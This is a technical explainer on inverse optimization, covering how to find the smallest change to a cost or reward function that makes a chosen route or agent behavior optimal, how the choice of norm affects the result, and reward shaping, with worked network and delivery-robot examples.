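# Inverse optimization and the smallest reward change that alters an agent's behavior

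## What is the smallest reward edit, and why compute it?

Inverse optimization starts with a decision and finds an objective that would make it optimal. In an ordinary, or forward, problem, a solver takes an objective, such as the travel time on every road, and finds the best feasible solution, such as the quickest route across town. In an inverse problem, the solver starts with a route and finds the smallest change to the map's travel times that would make that route the quickest. For an agent that acts to collect reward, the objective is a reward function and the solution is a way of behaving. A reward edit is then the difference between the original reward function and the nearest one under which a chosen behavior becomes the agent's best option, or under which an unwanted behavior stops being the best.

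### Forward, inverse and bilevel problems

Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, wrote down the version that most later work uses. Let $S$ be the set of feasible solutions and $c$ a vector of costs, so that a solution $x$ costs $c \cdot x$ in total. The forward problem is to minimize $c \cdot x$ over $S$. Now pick a feasible target $x^0$, which may or may not be optimal under $c$. The inverse problem is

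$$\min_d \; \|d - c\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d \cdot x^0 \le d \cdot x \;\text{ for every } x \in S.$$

The new cost vector is $d$ and the edit is $d - c$. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the edit as a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. We use L1 for now, though the choice of norm can change the answer a good deal.

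Suppose the target route takes 10 minutes and the only alternative, which shares no roads with it, takes 7. The target's gap, meaning how much worse it is than the best solution under the current objective, is 3 minutes. Taking 3 minutes off the target's roads closes the gap. No smaller total change can, because changing one road by a minute shifts the difference between the routes by at most a minute. *Inverse optimization problems with multiple weight functions* (Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga, 2022) proves a theorem of Hajdu's that, in any road network without loops of negative total travel time, the smallest L1 edit (the sum of the absolute changes) equals the gap.

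The constraint in the inverse problem contains a second optimization, since checking whether $x^0$ is best under $d$ means solving the forward problem for $d$. An optimization problem with another one inside it is called a bilevel problem. In a typical bilevel problem, a designer sets the objective, knowing that an agent will then optimize it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2025), in *Inverse Optimization*, a review that shares its title with Ahuja and Orlin's paper, describe the general form as a game in which a leader picks an incentive and a follower responds. The inverse problem is simpler because the target is already fixed, and only the smallest change that makes it optimal is unknown. Much of the field consists of ways to replace the inner problem with a list of ordinary equations and inequalities.

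The mathematics grew out of problems in seismology and traffic. Geophysicists had long inferred hidden properties of rock from the arrival times of seismic waves. Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, turned one such task into an optimization problem, in which the costs in a network are changed as little as possible so that given paths become shortest. They used the L2 norm, mostly because it was common and tractable, and they knew of no earlier method to compare theirs with. Ahuja and Orlin later brought the various network problems under one framework based on linear programming. Heuberger (2004), in *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, surveyed work by researchers who had been partly isolated from one another and proposed a common vocabulary. Chan and colleagues cover the much larger body of work since then, including sequential decisions,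 and remark that research on inferring rewards from behavior developed alongside it with little exchange. Heuberger credits Burton and Toint with founding the field, while *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) dates it from Ahuja and Orlin. That recent paper keeps the old basic definition, which is to find the parameters closest to a reference point that make a given solution optimal.

### Estimating an objective or changing one

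The same formula serves two purposes, which Chan and colleagues call estimation and design. In Burton and Toint's example of estimation, a seismologist does not know how long a wave takes to cross each cell of rock. The seismologist starts with guessed costs $c$, observes the path the wave takes, and uses the nearest $d$ consistent with that path as a better guess. In Heuberger's example of design, a planner has a facility in an awkward place, cannot afford to move it, and improves the surrounding roads until its location is the best one. This planner already knows the costs and pays to change them.

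Inverse reinforcement learning is an estimation problem, which Ng and Russell (2000) define in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Its standing difficulty is that behavior never determines the reward uniquely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a complete record of what an expert would do in every situation leaves the reward undetermined up to a "potential", an arbitrary number attached to each state, because rewards that differ by such a term produce identical behavior.

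Finding the smallest reward edit is a design problem. Whoever trains the agent wrote the reward or can at least query it, so the original reward doesn't have to be inferred. Many rewards can produce the same behavior, which makes estimation harder but lets the designer choose the one closest to the original. The designer does have to assume that the agent's decision process is known, an assumption Chan and colleagues associate with design applications in general. This is tolerable for a haulage company that minimizes its costs, but it is a strong assumption for a neural network that was trained toward higher reward and may never reach the optimum. Results about optimal behavior may not apply to such a network.

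### Rewards, policies and Q-values

A route is one decision, whereas an agent makes many in a row. The standard model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, usually between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it once and following a given policy $\pi$ afterwards:

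$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

Here $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected discounted reward from the next state onward. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value. An action's gap is the difference between the highest Q-value in that state and the action's own, assuming optimal behavior afterwards. Flipping every sign turns a network problem, which minimizes cost, into an agent's problem of maximizing reward, without changing the size of an edit.

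For example, a delivery robot at a garden gate receives a reward of 10 for handing over the parcel, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can cut across the lawn and deliver at once, take the path and deliver one step later, or take the road and deliver two steps later. All other rewards are zero, and the task ends at delivery. The Q-values at the gate are 10 for the lawn, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the path and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the road, so the robot crosses the lawn.

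The owner would prefer the path, whose gap is 1, and can adjust the reward for each action separately. Lowering the reward for crossing the lawn from 10 to 9 is enough, and so is adding a bonus of 1 for stepping onto the path. Raising the reward at the far end of the path would also work, but the increase has to be 1.11 because that reward arrives a step later and is discounted. The smallest L1 edit is therefore 1, and the first two edits both achieve it, though they change the rewards for different actions.

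### Ties, margins and the zero reward

When the lawn's reward is cut to 9, the path and the lawn have the same Q-value, so both are optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the optimal policies include every way of spreading probability over the optimal actions, so choosing between the two at random is also optimal. What the robot does then depends on factors outside the reward, such as the order in which its software lists the actions or the random numbers at the start of training. Leader–follower models can settle this by assumption. In the formulation that Chan and colleagues give, the leader optimizes over the follower's best responses as well as the incentives, so every tie breaks in the leader's favor, but a real follower may break ties differently.

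A designer therefore has to decide what counts as success. It may be enough that the target is among the best options, or the target may have to be the only best option. Or the designer may not care what the robot does so long as one unwanted option is not among the best. With the road as the target and the lawn as the unwanted option, the prices differ:

| Demand | Condition at the gate | Smallest L1 edit |
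|---|---|---|
| The road is among the best | Q(road) ≥ Q(lawn) and Q(road) ≥ Q(path) | 1.9 |
| The road is the only best | Q(road) ≥ Q(lawn) + ε and Q(road) ≥ Q(path) + ε | 1.9 + ε |
| The lawn is not among the best | Q(path) ≥ Q(lawn) + ε or Q(road) ≥ Q(lawn) + ε | 1 + ε |

Ruling out the lawn takes a smaller reward change than requiring the road because any other route may replace the lawn as the best one, and the path needs the smallest change to do so. Forbidding a behavior is also harder to compute in larger problems because the condition can be met by one alternative or another.

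The margin ε is a fixed positive amount by which the wanted option must beat its rivals. Without it, neither the requirement that the wanted option be the sole winner nor the requirement that the lawn lose would have a smallest edit. An edit of 1.9 only produces a tie. Any larger edit, even 1.901, puts the road strictly ahead, and there is no smallest number above 1.9.

The argument holds for any norm. With finitely many rivals, strict inequalities define an open set of objectives, so every member can move slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Suppose $c$ lies outside the set and $d$ is the member nearest to it. Moving $d$ slightly toward $c$ gives a point that is still in the set but closer to $c$, so $d$ cannot be the nearest. Replacing "better" with "better by at least ε" makes the set closed, and a nearest point then exists whenever some reward meets the requirement.

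The mathematics does not determine the margin ε, and the significance of a given value depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal, but a margin of 0.1 is substantial when rewards are around 1 and negligible when they are around 1,000.

A margin also rules out the degenerate answer of setting every reward to zero. With zero rewards, all policies earn the same, so every policy is optimal, including the target. Researchers who estimate rewards have known about this problem from the start. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. Ng and Russell's early method, as Chan and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem by favoring rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by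 as much as possible.

In design problems, the known starting reward often keeps the answer from being zero everywhere, but it doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an agent can switch a machine on for a reward of 1 or leave it off for a reward fixed at 0. Leaving it off is optimal once the reward for switching on is 0 or below, so the smallest edit lowers that reward to 0. Both rewards are then zero, which makes the agent indifferent, so it may still switch the machine on. If leaving it off must be better by a margin ε > 0, the smallest edit lowers the reward for switching on to −ε, and the machine stays off.

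### What the number is for

A reward function usually supports many behaviors. Someone who finds that it also favors a bad one could write a new reward function, but would then have to recheck everything the old one got right. A small edit changes the other gaps between actions less, and an action stays ahead if its lead is larger than the change. In the garden example, lowering the lawn's reward by slightly more than 1 makes the robot take the path and doesn't change the path's lead over the road.

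Sometimes the edit is a charge that people pay. Ahuja and Orlin describe a transport planner who wants drivers to spread over a network in the pattern with the lowest total travel time, although each driver cares only about his or her own trip. Tolls can lead drivers to choose routes that produce this pattern. The L1 version of the inverse problem minimizes the total toll, and the L-infinity version minimizes the highest toll on any one road.

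Chan and colleagues work through an example in which a government wants to keep hazardous cargo away from crowded areas. The government first finds the lowest-risk routes as if it controlled the trucks, then solves an inverse problem for the cheapest tolls that would make the carrier choose those routes. The inverse problem counts only tolls on roads the carrier uses, so a prohibitive toll on a road through the town center adds nothing to the total. This makes sense for someone who pays rewards in cash, but not for someone worried about side effects, because the toll on the unused road is still a large change to the carrier's objective.

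The smallest edit that would let another behavior overtake the agent's current one also measures how fragile the current behavior is, because any smaller error in the reward leaves it optimal. The robot's habit of crossing the lawn has a lead of 1 in rewards of 10. If a safe habit had a lead of only 0.01, in rewards derived from noisy human ratings, the robot's owner would want to know. Watching the robot would not reveal this, because an optimizing agent acts the same with a lead of 0.01 as with a lead of 5 until the reward changes.

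## How is the smallest change to a linear objective found?

Comparing three Q-values was enough to find the smallest edit in the garden gate example. Most problems have too many solutions to compare one by one. A road network with a few hundred junctions can have more routes than anyone could list, and a problem about continuous quantities, such as tons of grain, has infinitely many solutions. When the objective and the constraints are linear, duality replaces these comparisons with a short list of equations and inequalities.

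### Turning two levels into one

A linear program minimizes a linear cost subject to linear constraints:

$$\min_x \; c \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot x \ge b_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Suppose a buyer needs at least one ton of grain. Supplier 1 charges 3 per ton and supplier 2 charges 5. If the buyer orders $x_1$ tons from supplier 1 and $x_2$ tons from supplier 2, the cost is $3x_1 + 5x_2$ and the constraints are $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$. To minimize the cost, the buyer orders one ton from supplier 1. A planner who can change the prices wants the buyer to order the ton from supplier 2 instead, so the target is $x^0 = (0, 1)$.

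Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual. Give each constraint a multiplier $\pi_i \ge 0$, multiply both sides of the constraint by it, and add the results. If the left-hand sides add up to exactly $c \cdot x$, then the right-hand sides add up to a number below which no feasible cost can fall. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest such bound:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_i b_i \pi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i a_i = c, \quad \pi_i \ge 0.$$

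In the grain example, adding 3 times the first constraint to 2 times $x_2 \ge 0$ gives $3x_1 + 5x_2 \ge 3$, so no order costs less than 3. Buying from supplier 1 costs exactly 3, so it is optimal.

The same multipliers can test any feasible $x^0$. The difference between its cost and the dual bound is

$$c \cdot x^0 - \sum_i b_i \pi_i = \sum_i \pi_i \,(a_i \cdot x^0 - b_i).$$

The bracket is the slack in constraint $i$, the amount by which $x^0$ exceeds the requirement. No term in the sum is negative, so the difference is zero only if every term is zero, which means each constraint has a zero multiplier or zero slack. This condition is called complementary slackness. If some dual solution satisfies it, the cost of $x^0$ equals a lower bound on all costs, so $x^0$ is optimal. The converse also holds by strong duality, the fact that the best dual bound equals the lowest cost in any linear program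 with an optimal solution.

Now replace $c$ with an unknown $d$. The target is optimal under $d$ exactly when there are multipliers with

$$d = \sum_i \pi_i a_i, \qquad \pi_i \ge 0, \qquad \pi_i = 0 \text{ wherever } x^0 \text{ leaves slack.}$$

These conditions contain no inner optimization, so the two-level problem has become an ordinary one-level problem. The unknowns $d$ and $\pi$ both appear in them linearly. Chan and colleagues note that strong duality gives an equivalent version, in which the equation $d \cdot x^0 = \sum_i b_i \pi_i$ replaces the slackness condition.

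The step works because the planner has specified the whole target. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2025) points out that a complete target determines which constraints have slack before the planner chooses $d$. If the planner could also change the right-hand sides $b_i$, the slack would be unknown too, and the complementary slackness conditions would contain products of two unknowns.

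In the grain example, the target $(0, 1)$ leaves slack only in $x_2 \ge 0$. The other two constraints are tight, meaning that they have no slack, so

$$d = \pi_1 (1, 1) + \pi_2 (1, 0), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge 0.$$

This answer matches common sense. Supplier 2's price must be no higher than supplier 1's, and it can't be negative, because the buyer would then order without limit.

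### The optimality cone

The objectives that pass this test form the target's optimality cone, the set of all combinations of the tight constraints' vectors $a_i$ with nonnegative multipliers. It is a cone because multiplying any member by a positive number gives another member. Ahuja and Orlin (1998) observe in *Inverse Optimization, Part I* that the inverse problem is then to find the point $d$ in the cone nearest to a given point $c$ outside it.

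Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, draw this as a ball around $c$ that grows until it first touches the cone. The norm determines the shape of the ball. For Euclidean distance, the point of contact is the projection of $c$ onto the cone, which takes the grain prices from (3, 5) to (4, 4). Under L1 there are many nearest points, because moving to any pair of equal prices between 3 and 5 changes the prices by a total of 2.

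All of these answers leave the suppliers tied. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, state that in general a solution is optimal when the objective lies anywhere in its cone, and uniquely optimal exactly when the objective lies in the cone's interior. A ball growing around the original objective first touches the cone at its boundary, so the smallest edit without a margin only produces a tie.

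Some targets have much thinner cones than others. Suppose the planner wants the buyer to order half a ton from each supplier. Only the constraint on the total is tight, so the cone is just the ray of equal prices. A ray in a plane has no interior, so no prices can make the even split the only best order. By the rule in Ahmadi and colleagues, only a corner of the feasible set can be a unique optimum. If the target is instead a full ton from each supplier, no constraint is tight and the cone contains only the price vector (0, 0), so the smallest edit sets the whole objective to zero. Bulut and Ralphs note that the cone contains only the zero vector for any target in the interior of a full-dimensional feasible set.

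Bulut and Ralphs also criticize the usual distance measure because $d$ and $2d$ lead to the same choices but lie at different distances from $c$. So when a reward matters only through how it ranks options, part of the measured change may just rescale the reward, which does not affect behavior.

### Which familiar problem does each norm give?

The conditions for optimality are linear, but the size of the edit contains absolute values, which a standard technique removes. The L1 version splits each change into an increase and a decrease, $d_j - c_j = \alpha_j - \beta_j$ with both parts nonnegative, and minimizes the sum of all the parts. The L-infinity version minimizes a single number $\theta$ subject to $-\theta \le d_j - c_j \le \theta$ for every $j$. In both cases the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program. *Calculating some inverse linear programming problems* (Zhang and Liu,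 1996) developed a method from the optimality conditions, and Ahuja and Orlin credit Zhang and Liu with the L1 result. Ahuja and Orlin's 2001 paper added weights, so that changes to some costs can count for more than changes to others, and treated the L-infinity norm.

They also found that the dual of the inverse problem closely resembles the forward problem. To see why, consider a move $y$ away from the target that breaks none of the tight constraints, so that $a_i \cdot y \ge 0$ for each of them. If the move saves money under $c$, the saving is $-c \cdot y$. Under any $d$ in the optimality cone the move must save nothing, so $d \cdot y \ge 0$. The edit therefore has to cancel the whole saving:

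$$-c \cdot y \;\le\; (d - c) \cdot y \;\le\; \Big(\sum_j |d_j - c_j|\Big) \cdot \max_j |y_j|.$$

If no component of $y$ is larger than 1 in size, the L1 edit is at least as large as the saving, so each such move gives a lower bound on the edit. By linear programming duality, the largest of these bounds is exact, so the smallest L1 edit equals the greatest saving available when each variable may move by at most 1. L-infinity measures an edit by its largest single change instead of the sum of its changes, and the limit of 1 then applies to the total movement across all variables.

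In a route problem each link is either used or unused, so a limit of 1 per link still allows a complete switch from the target to any other route. The greatest saving is therefore the target's gap, which an ordinary shortest-path calculation finds. This is why an edit of 3 minutes was necessary and sufficient in the two-route example.

Ahuja and Orlin worked out similar reductions for several network problems. In the assignment problem, a manager matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. In the minimum-cost flow problem, a shipper moves goods from places with a surplus to places with a shortage over links of limited capacity.

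| Forward problem | L1, equal weights | L1, unequal weights | L-infinity, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Shortest path | Minimum-cost flow | Minimum mean cycle |
| Assignment | Assignment | Minimum-cost flow | Minimum mean cycle |
| Minimum-cost flow | Minimum-cost flow with capacities of 1 | Minimum-cost flow | Minimum mean cycle |

The cycles in the last column come from comparing a plan with a rival plan. The comparison gives one or more cycles that run forward along the links the rival adds and backward along the links it drops, with the dropped links' costs counted as savings. Under the L-infinity bound, the saving per link matters, so the cycle with the lowest average cost per link determines the size of the edit.

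For shortest paths under L1 with equal weights, there is also an explicit formula for the new costs. Let $D(i)$ be the shortest travel time from the start to junction $i$. The reduced cost of a link from $i$ to $j$ is

$$D(i) + c_{ij} - D(j),$$

the time a driver loses by reaching $j$ over this link instead of by the fastest way. Lower every link on the target route by its reduced cost and leave all other links alone. The losses along the route add up to its gap, so the edit has the right size. Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part II*, apply the formula to a network of 12 junctions where the shortest route costs 95 and the target costs 130. The target has four links that the shortest route lacks, and lowering them by 10, 10, 0 and 15 closes the gap of 35.

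### Three routes across town

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its three routes share no links.

| Route | Links | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 (taking 4, 2, 2 and 2) | 10 |

A planner wants drivers to take C. Write $e(A)$ for the sum of the changes to A's links, and likewise for B and C. Route C is optimal if its new time is no longer than either rival's, which requires

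$$e(A) - e(C) \ge 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad e(B) - e(C) \ge 1.$$

Cutting C's first link from 4 to 1 meets both conditions, and the L1 edit is 3. To show that nothing smaller works, multiply the first condition by $\lambda_A \ge 0$ and the second by $\lambda_B \ge 0$, then add them:

$$\lambda_A\, e(A) + \lambda_B\, e(B) - (\lambda_A + \lambda_B)\, e(C) \;\ge\; 3\lambda_A + \lambda_B.$$

If the multipliers satisfy $\lambda_A + \lambda_B \le 1$, the change to each link has a coefficient of at most 1 in absolute value, so the left-hand side can't exceed the sum of the absolute changes. The L1 size of the edit is therefore at least $3\lambda_A + \lambda_B$. This bound is highest at $\lambda_A = 1$ and $\lambda_B = 0$, where it equals 3. An edit of size 3 exists, so 3 is the minimum.

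Each multiplier is also the rate at which the smallest edit grows as that rival's lead over the target grows, so the rivals with positive multipliers determine the size of the edit. Here A is the only such rival. The edit would rise from 3 to 4 if A took 6 minutes instead of 7, but would stay at 3 if B took 8.5 minutes instead of 9.

The planner still needs B's condition even though its multiplier is zero. Without it, adding 3 minutes to A would look like a valid answer. Routes A and C would then both take 10 minutes, but everyone would drive along B in 9. With the condition included, at least 1 of the 3 minutes has to come off C. The other 2 can be added to A, which leaves all three routes at 9 minutes.

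A rival can help define the optimality cone and still have a zero multiplier. For problems with integer variables, *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* shows that a small set of rivals can define the whole cone and that the rest are redundant. In this network, neither A nor B is redundant, because each excludes some travel times that the other allows. B has a zero multiplier only because of the travel times the planner starts from.

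B can also affect the result when the weights are unequal. Suppose each minute cut from C counts five times in the total, perhaps because C would need expensive roadworks. The smallest edit by weighted size then leaves C alone and adds 3 minutes to A and 1 to B, for a total of 4. In the proof, the coefficient on C's links can be as large as 5, while those on A and B still can't exceed 1. Setting $\lambda_A = \lambda_B = 1$ gives a bound of 3 + 1 = 4. In this dual solution, one unit of traffic flows down A and another down B, which is why the weighted version of the shortest-path problem becomes a flow problem.

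Applying the reduced-cost formula to C produces a negative travel time. Measured from the start, the shortest times to C's three intermediate junctions are 4, 6 and 8, and the shortest time to the destination is 7, by way of A. The first three links of C have reduced costs of zero, and the last has a reduced cost of 8 + 2 − 7 = 3, so the formula lowers that link from 2 to −1. The edit is the right size, but no road has a negative travel time. Measuring distances to the destination instead places the whole reduction on the first link, which falls from 4 to 1. Requiring $d_j \ge 0$ is a more general remedy. Ahuja and Orlin note that such limits leave the structure of the problem unchanged, although they can make the smallest edit larger.

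### Adding a margin

Cutting C's first link to 1 only ties C with A. If C must beat both A and B by at least ε, the conditions become $e(A) - e(C) \ge 3 + \varepsilon$ and $e(B) - e(C) \ge 1 + \varepsilon$. The same multipliers can be used to show that the edit must be at least 3 + ε, and cutting C's first link by that amount achieves it. If ε is half a minute, the first link falls from 4 to 0.5 and C takes 6.5 minutes.

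When quantities are continuous, no fixed margin can hold against every feasible alternative. For example, ordering 0.001 tons from supplier 1 and 0.999 tons from supplier 2 costs almost the same as ordering a full ton from supplier 2 at any reasonable prices. One can instead apply the margin only to the other corners of the feasible set, as in the route example, or apply it to the dual multipliers.

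Buchheim and Duer use multipliers to test whether any permitted objective makes a target uniquely optimal. They first check that the target is a corner, then find the largest ε such that every tight constraint has a multiplier of at least ε. The target can be the only optimum exactly when this ε is positive. In the grain example, requiring both multipliers to be at least some small ε gives $d_1 \ge d_2 + \varepsilon$ and $d_2 \ge \varepsilon$, and raises the smallest L1 edit from 2 to 2 + ε.

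A margin on the multipliers can differ from the margin over rival solutions. In the three-route network, if the multiplier for every unused link must be at least ε, then C must beat B by at least ε and A by at least 2ε, because A has two links.

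## How does the choice of norm change the edit?

Cutting the first link of route C from 4 minutes to 1 ties C with the fastest route, and no edit that does so has a smaller L1 size. Under L2 and L-infinity, a smaller edit produces the same tie by changing six links by half a minute each.

### A formula for one rival

Suppose the target $x^0$ trails a rival $x$ by a gap $g$, so that $c \cdot x^0 - c \cdot x = g$. The vector $v = x - x^0$ records how the two solutions differ. For routes, it is 1 on links that only the rival uses, −1 on links that only the target uses, and 0 elsewhere. An edit $e$ closes the gap if $(c + e) \cdot x^0 \le (c + e) \cdot x$, which simplifies to

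$$v \cdot e \ge g.$$

The dual norm of $v$ is the most that an edit of size 1 can contribute to the left-hand side:

$$\|v\|_* = \max\{\, v \cdot u \;:\; \|u\| \le 1 \,\}.$$

An edit $e$ therefore closes at most $\|e\| \, \|v\|_*$ of the gap. Multiplying the best $u$ by $g / \|v\|_*$ closes exactly $g$, so

$$\text{smallest edit} = \frac{g}{\|v\|_*}.$$

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) derives the same formula for the smallest change that satisfies one linear equation.

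The L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. Routes A and C share no links, so $v$ has six entries of size 1. Route C takes 3 minutes longer than route A.

| Norm of the edit | Dual norm of v | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest entry = 1 | 3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length = √6 | 3/√6 ≈ 1.22 |
| L-infinity | sum of the entries = 6 | 0.5 |

Closing C's gap with route B takes a smaller edit than closing its gap with A under all three norms, because C is only 1 minute behind B. The edits that close the gap with A also put C ahead of B.

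### Few large changes or many small ones

The three sizes are not comparable with one another, since each norm measures something different. Applying all the norms to the same edits is more informative:

| Edit | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Links changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut C's first link by 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Cut each of C's links by 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Cut each of C's links by 0.5, add 0.5 to each of A's | 3 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 6 |

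All three edits are optimal under L1, so an optimal L1 edit can change a single link but doesn't have to. L2 and L-infinity both favor spreading the change, and here the last edit is optimal under both because every link counts equally in the comparison.

The choice of norm changes the edit when the entries of $v$ differ in size. In 2015, Chan and colleagues derived the form of the change under each norm for a related problem, in which the solution moves and the constraints stay fixed. Under L1, the whole change is made to one entry with the largest coefficient. Under L2, the changes are proportional to the coefficients, and under L-infinity they are all the same size.

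The delivery robot's reward shows how the norms differ. The comparison between the path and the lawn depends on the rewards for crossing the lawn, stepping onto the path, and delivering from the path's far end. The last reward is multiplied by 0.9 because it arrives a step later. The gap between the two routes' total rewards is 1.

| Norm | Lawn | Step onto path | Delivery from path | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
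| L1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L2 | −0.356 | +0.356 | +0.320 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | −0.345 | +0.345 | +0.345 | 0.345 |

Under L1, the owner could just as well put the whole change on the reward for stepping onto the path, but not on the delivery reward, because each unit of change there closes the gap by only 0.9.

Weights change these shapes. If the L-infinity size is the largest value of $w_i |e_i|$, an entry with a weight of 5 moves a fifth as far as an entry with a weight of 1, and the dual norm becomes the sum of $|v_i| / w_i$. Suppose C's links have a weight of 5. The dual norm falls from 6 to 2 + 4/5 = 2.8, and the size of the smallest edit rises to 3/2.8 ≈ 1.07. A's links each gain 1.07 minutes, while C's links each lose only 0.21. Route C then takes 9.14 minutes, which is slower than B, so the planner has to lengthen B as well.

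### Finding an L-infinity edit with an ordinary solver

Under L-infinity, having several rivals does not complicate the edit. In *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I*, Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2023) prove that some optimal edit always has a uniform form. With equal weights, it lowers the cost of every element of the target by δ and raises the cost of every other element by δ. If the planner has limited how much each cost can change, a cost that reaches its limit stops there. The proof relies on the fact that when no cost may move by more than δ, moving every cost as far as allowed in the target's favor works at least as well against each rival as any other edit.

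Only δ is then unknown. Without limits on the changes, δ is the largest ratio, over all rivals, of the gap to the number of elements in exactly one of the two solutions. For C, the ratios are 3/6 and 1/5, so δ is 0.5.

An earlier example from Bérczi and colleagues leaves out part of the uniform edit. The target has one element that costs 1, and its only rival has two elements that cost nothing. They give 1/2 as the smallest L-infinity edit, which raises the cost of both of the rival's elements. But the later formula gives 1/3, because the edit can also lower the cost of the target's element. The example still shows that an L-infinity edit can be smaller than the gap.

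To find δ in a large problem, Bérczi and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Solve the forward problem under the current costs.
2. Stop if the target costs no more than the solver's answer.
3. Otherwise, raise δ just enough to tie the target with that answer, and return to the first step.

Suppose B takes 7.2 minutes instead of 9. The solver first returns A, and δ = 0.5 ties it with C at 8 minutes. B now takes 7.7 minutes, so the solver returns B. Closing the remaining 0.3-minute gap over five links raises δ by 0.06 to 0.56, where C is optimal. A is still the fastest route on the original map and alone determines the L1 edit of 3, but B determines the L-infinity edit because it differs from C in fewer links.

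The method resembles Newton's method for finding where a curve reaches zero. Each round solves a simple one-rival problem and uses the answer as the next guess. It needs only a solver for the forward problem, and with $n$ elements and equal weights it calls the solver at most on the order of $n^2$ times. For routes, lowering travel times can create a loop whose total time is negative, and Bérczi and colleagues don't know how to make the algorithm avoid this.

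L2 has no such shortcut, so a solver has to consider the rivals together. If B took 7 minutes, the one-rival formula would give 1.22 for A and 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 for B, but the smallest L2 edit that handles both has size 1.39.

### Counting changes and sharing them evenly

Hamming distance counts the entries that change and ignores the size of each change, so a cut of 3 and a cut of 300 to the same link both count as 1. It isn't a norm, because doubling an edit doesn't double the count. The minimum for route C is 1, because a large enough cut to any one of C's links puts C ahead of both rivals.

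The bottleneck Hamming distance gives each entry a weight and measures an edit by the highest weight among the entries it changes. If the weights stand for the seniority of the person who must approve each change, the smallest edit is the one whose most senior approver is as junior as possible. Bérczi and colleagues solve this version by raising a threshold one weight at a time. At each threshold, they change every entry with a weight up to that level as far as necessary in the target's favor, then use the solver to check whether the target is optimal. This takes at most on the order of $n$ solver calls.

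The span measures how unequal the changes are. *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization II* (Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga, 2023) defines it as the largest signed change minus the smallest, and proposes it for planners who care about fairness more than about the total. An edit with a span of zero changes every link by the same amount, but it can still alter the best route because routes have different numbers of links. Taking 1.5 minutes off every link saves 6 minutes on C and 3 on A, so both take 4 minutes and C is optimal. The L1 size of this edit is 10.5, more than three times the minimum.

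At least one optimal span edit shifts every cost by the same amount and the target's costs by a further amount, so the algorithm must find two numbers instead of one, which makes the search much harder. Lengthening every link penalizes rivals with more links than the target and helps those with fewer, so an algorithm that deals with one rival at a time could alternate between the two kinds forever. Bérczi and colleagues' algorithm keeps track of the latest rival of each kind and eliminates the two together. With equal weights, their bound on the number of solver calls grows as $n^8$, which is polynomial but too large to guarantee a practical running time on a network with a thousand links.

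### Large edits that change nothing

All of these measures treat the reward as a list of numbers. A reward designer cares about what the agent does, and the size of a change to those numbers can be completely unrelated to how much the agent's behavior changes.

Doubling every reward is a large edit that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A worse problem is that a small edit can reverse how a reward ranks policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that if $R$ is any reward that distinguishes between policies, $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are very close in L2 but rank all policies in opposite orders. A small L2 distance therefore doesn't guarantee similar behavior unless one also knows the scale of the rewards.

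For L2, we can solve the scale problem by measuring the edit as an angle, since angles don't depend on scale. The point of the optimality cone nearest to $c$ also makes the smallest angle with $c$, as long as that point isn't zero. In the grain example, moving the prices from (3, 5) to (4, 4) turns the price vector by about 14 degrees in any currency.

Reward shaping is harder to remove. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses that designers add to speed up learning. They showed that a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it comes from a potential Φ over the states:

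$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any sequence of states, the discounted bonuses cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the first state and a final term. The $-\Phi$ term is the same whatever the agent does. The final term vanishes if the process never ends, or if it ends in a state with zero potential.

If the far end of the robot's path has a potential of 100 and every other state has a potential of 0, the robot receives 90 for stepping onto the path and loses 100 when it delivers from there. The path's Q-value is still 90 + 0.9 × (10 − 100) = 9, so the robot still crosses the lawn. This edit has an L1 size of 190, while the edit that makes the path optimal has a size of 1.

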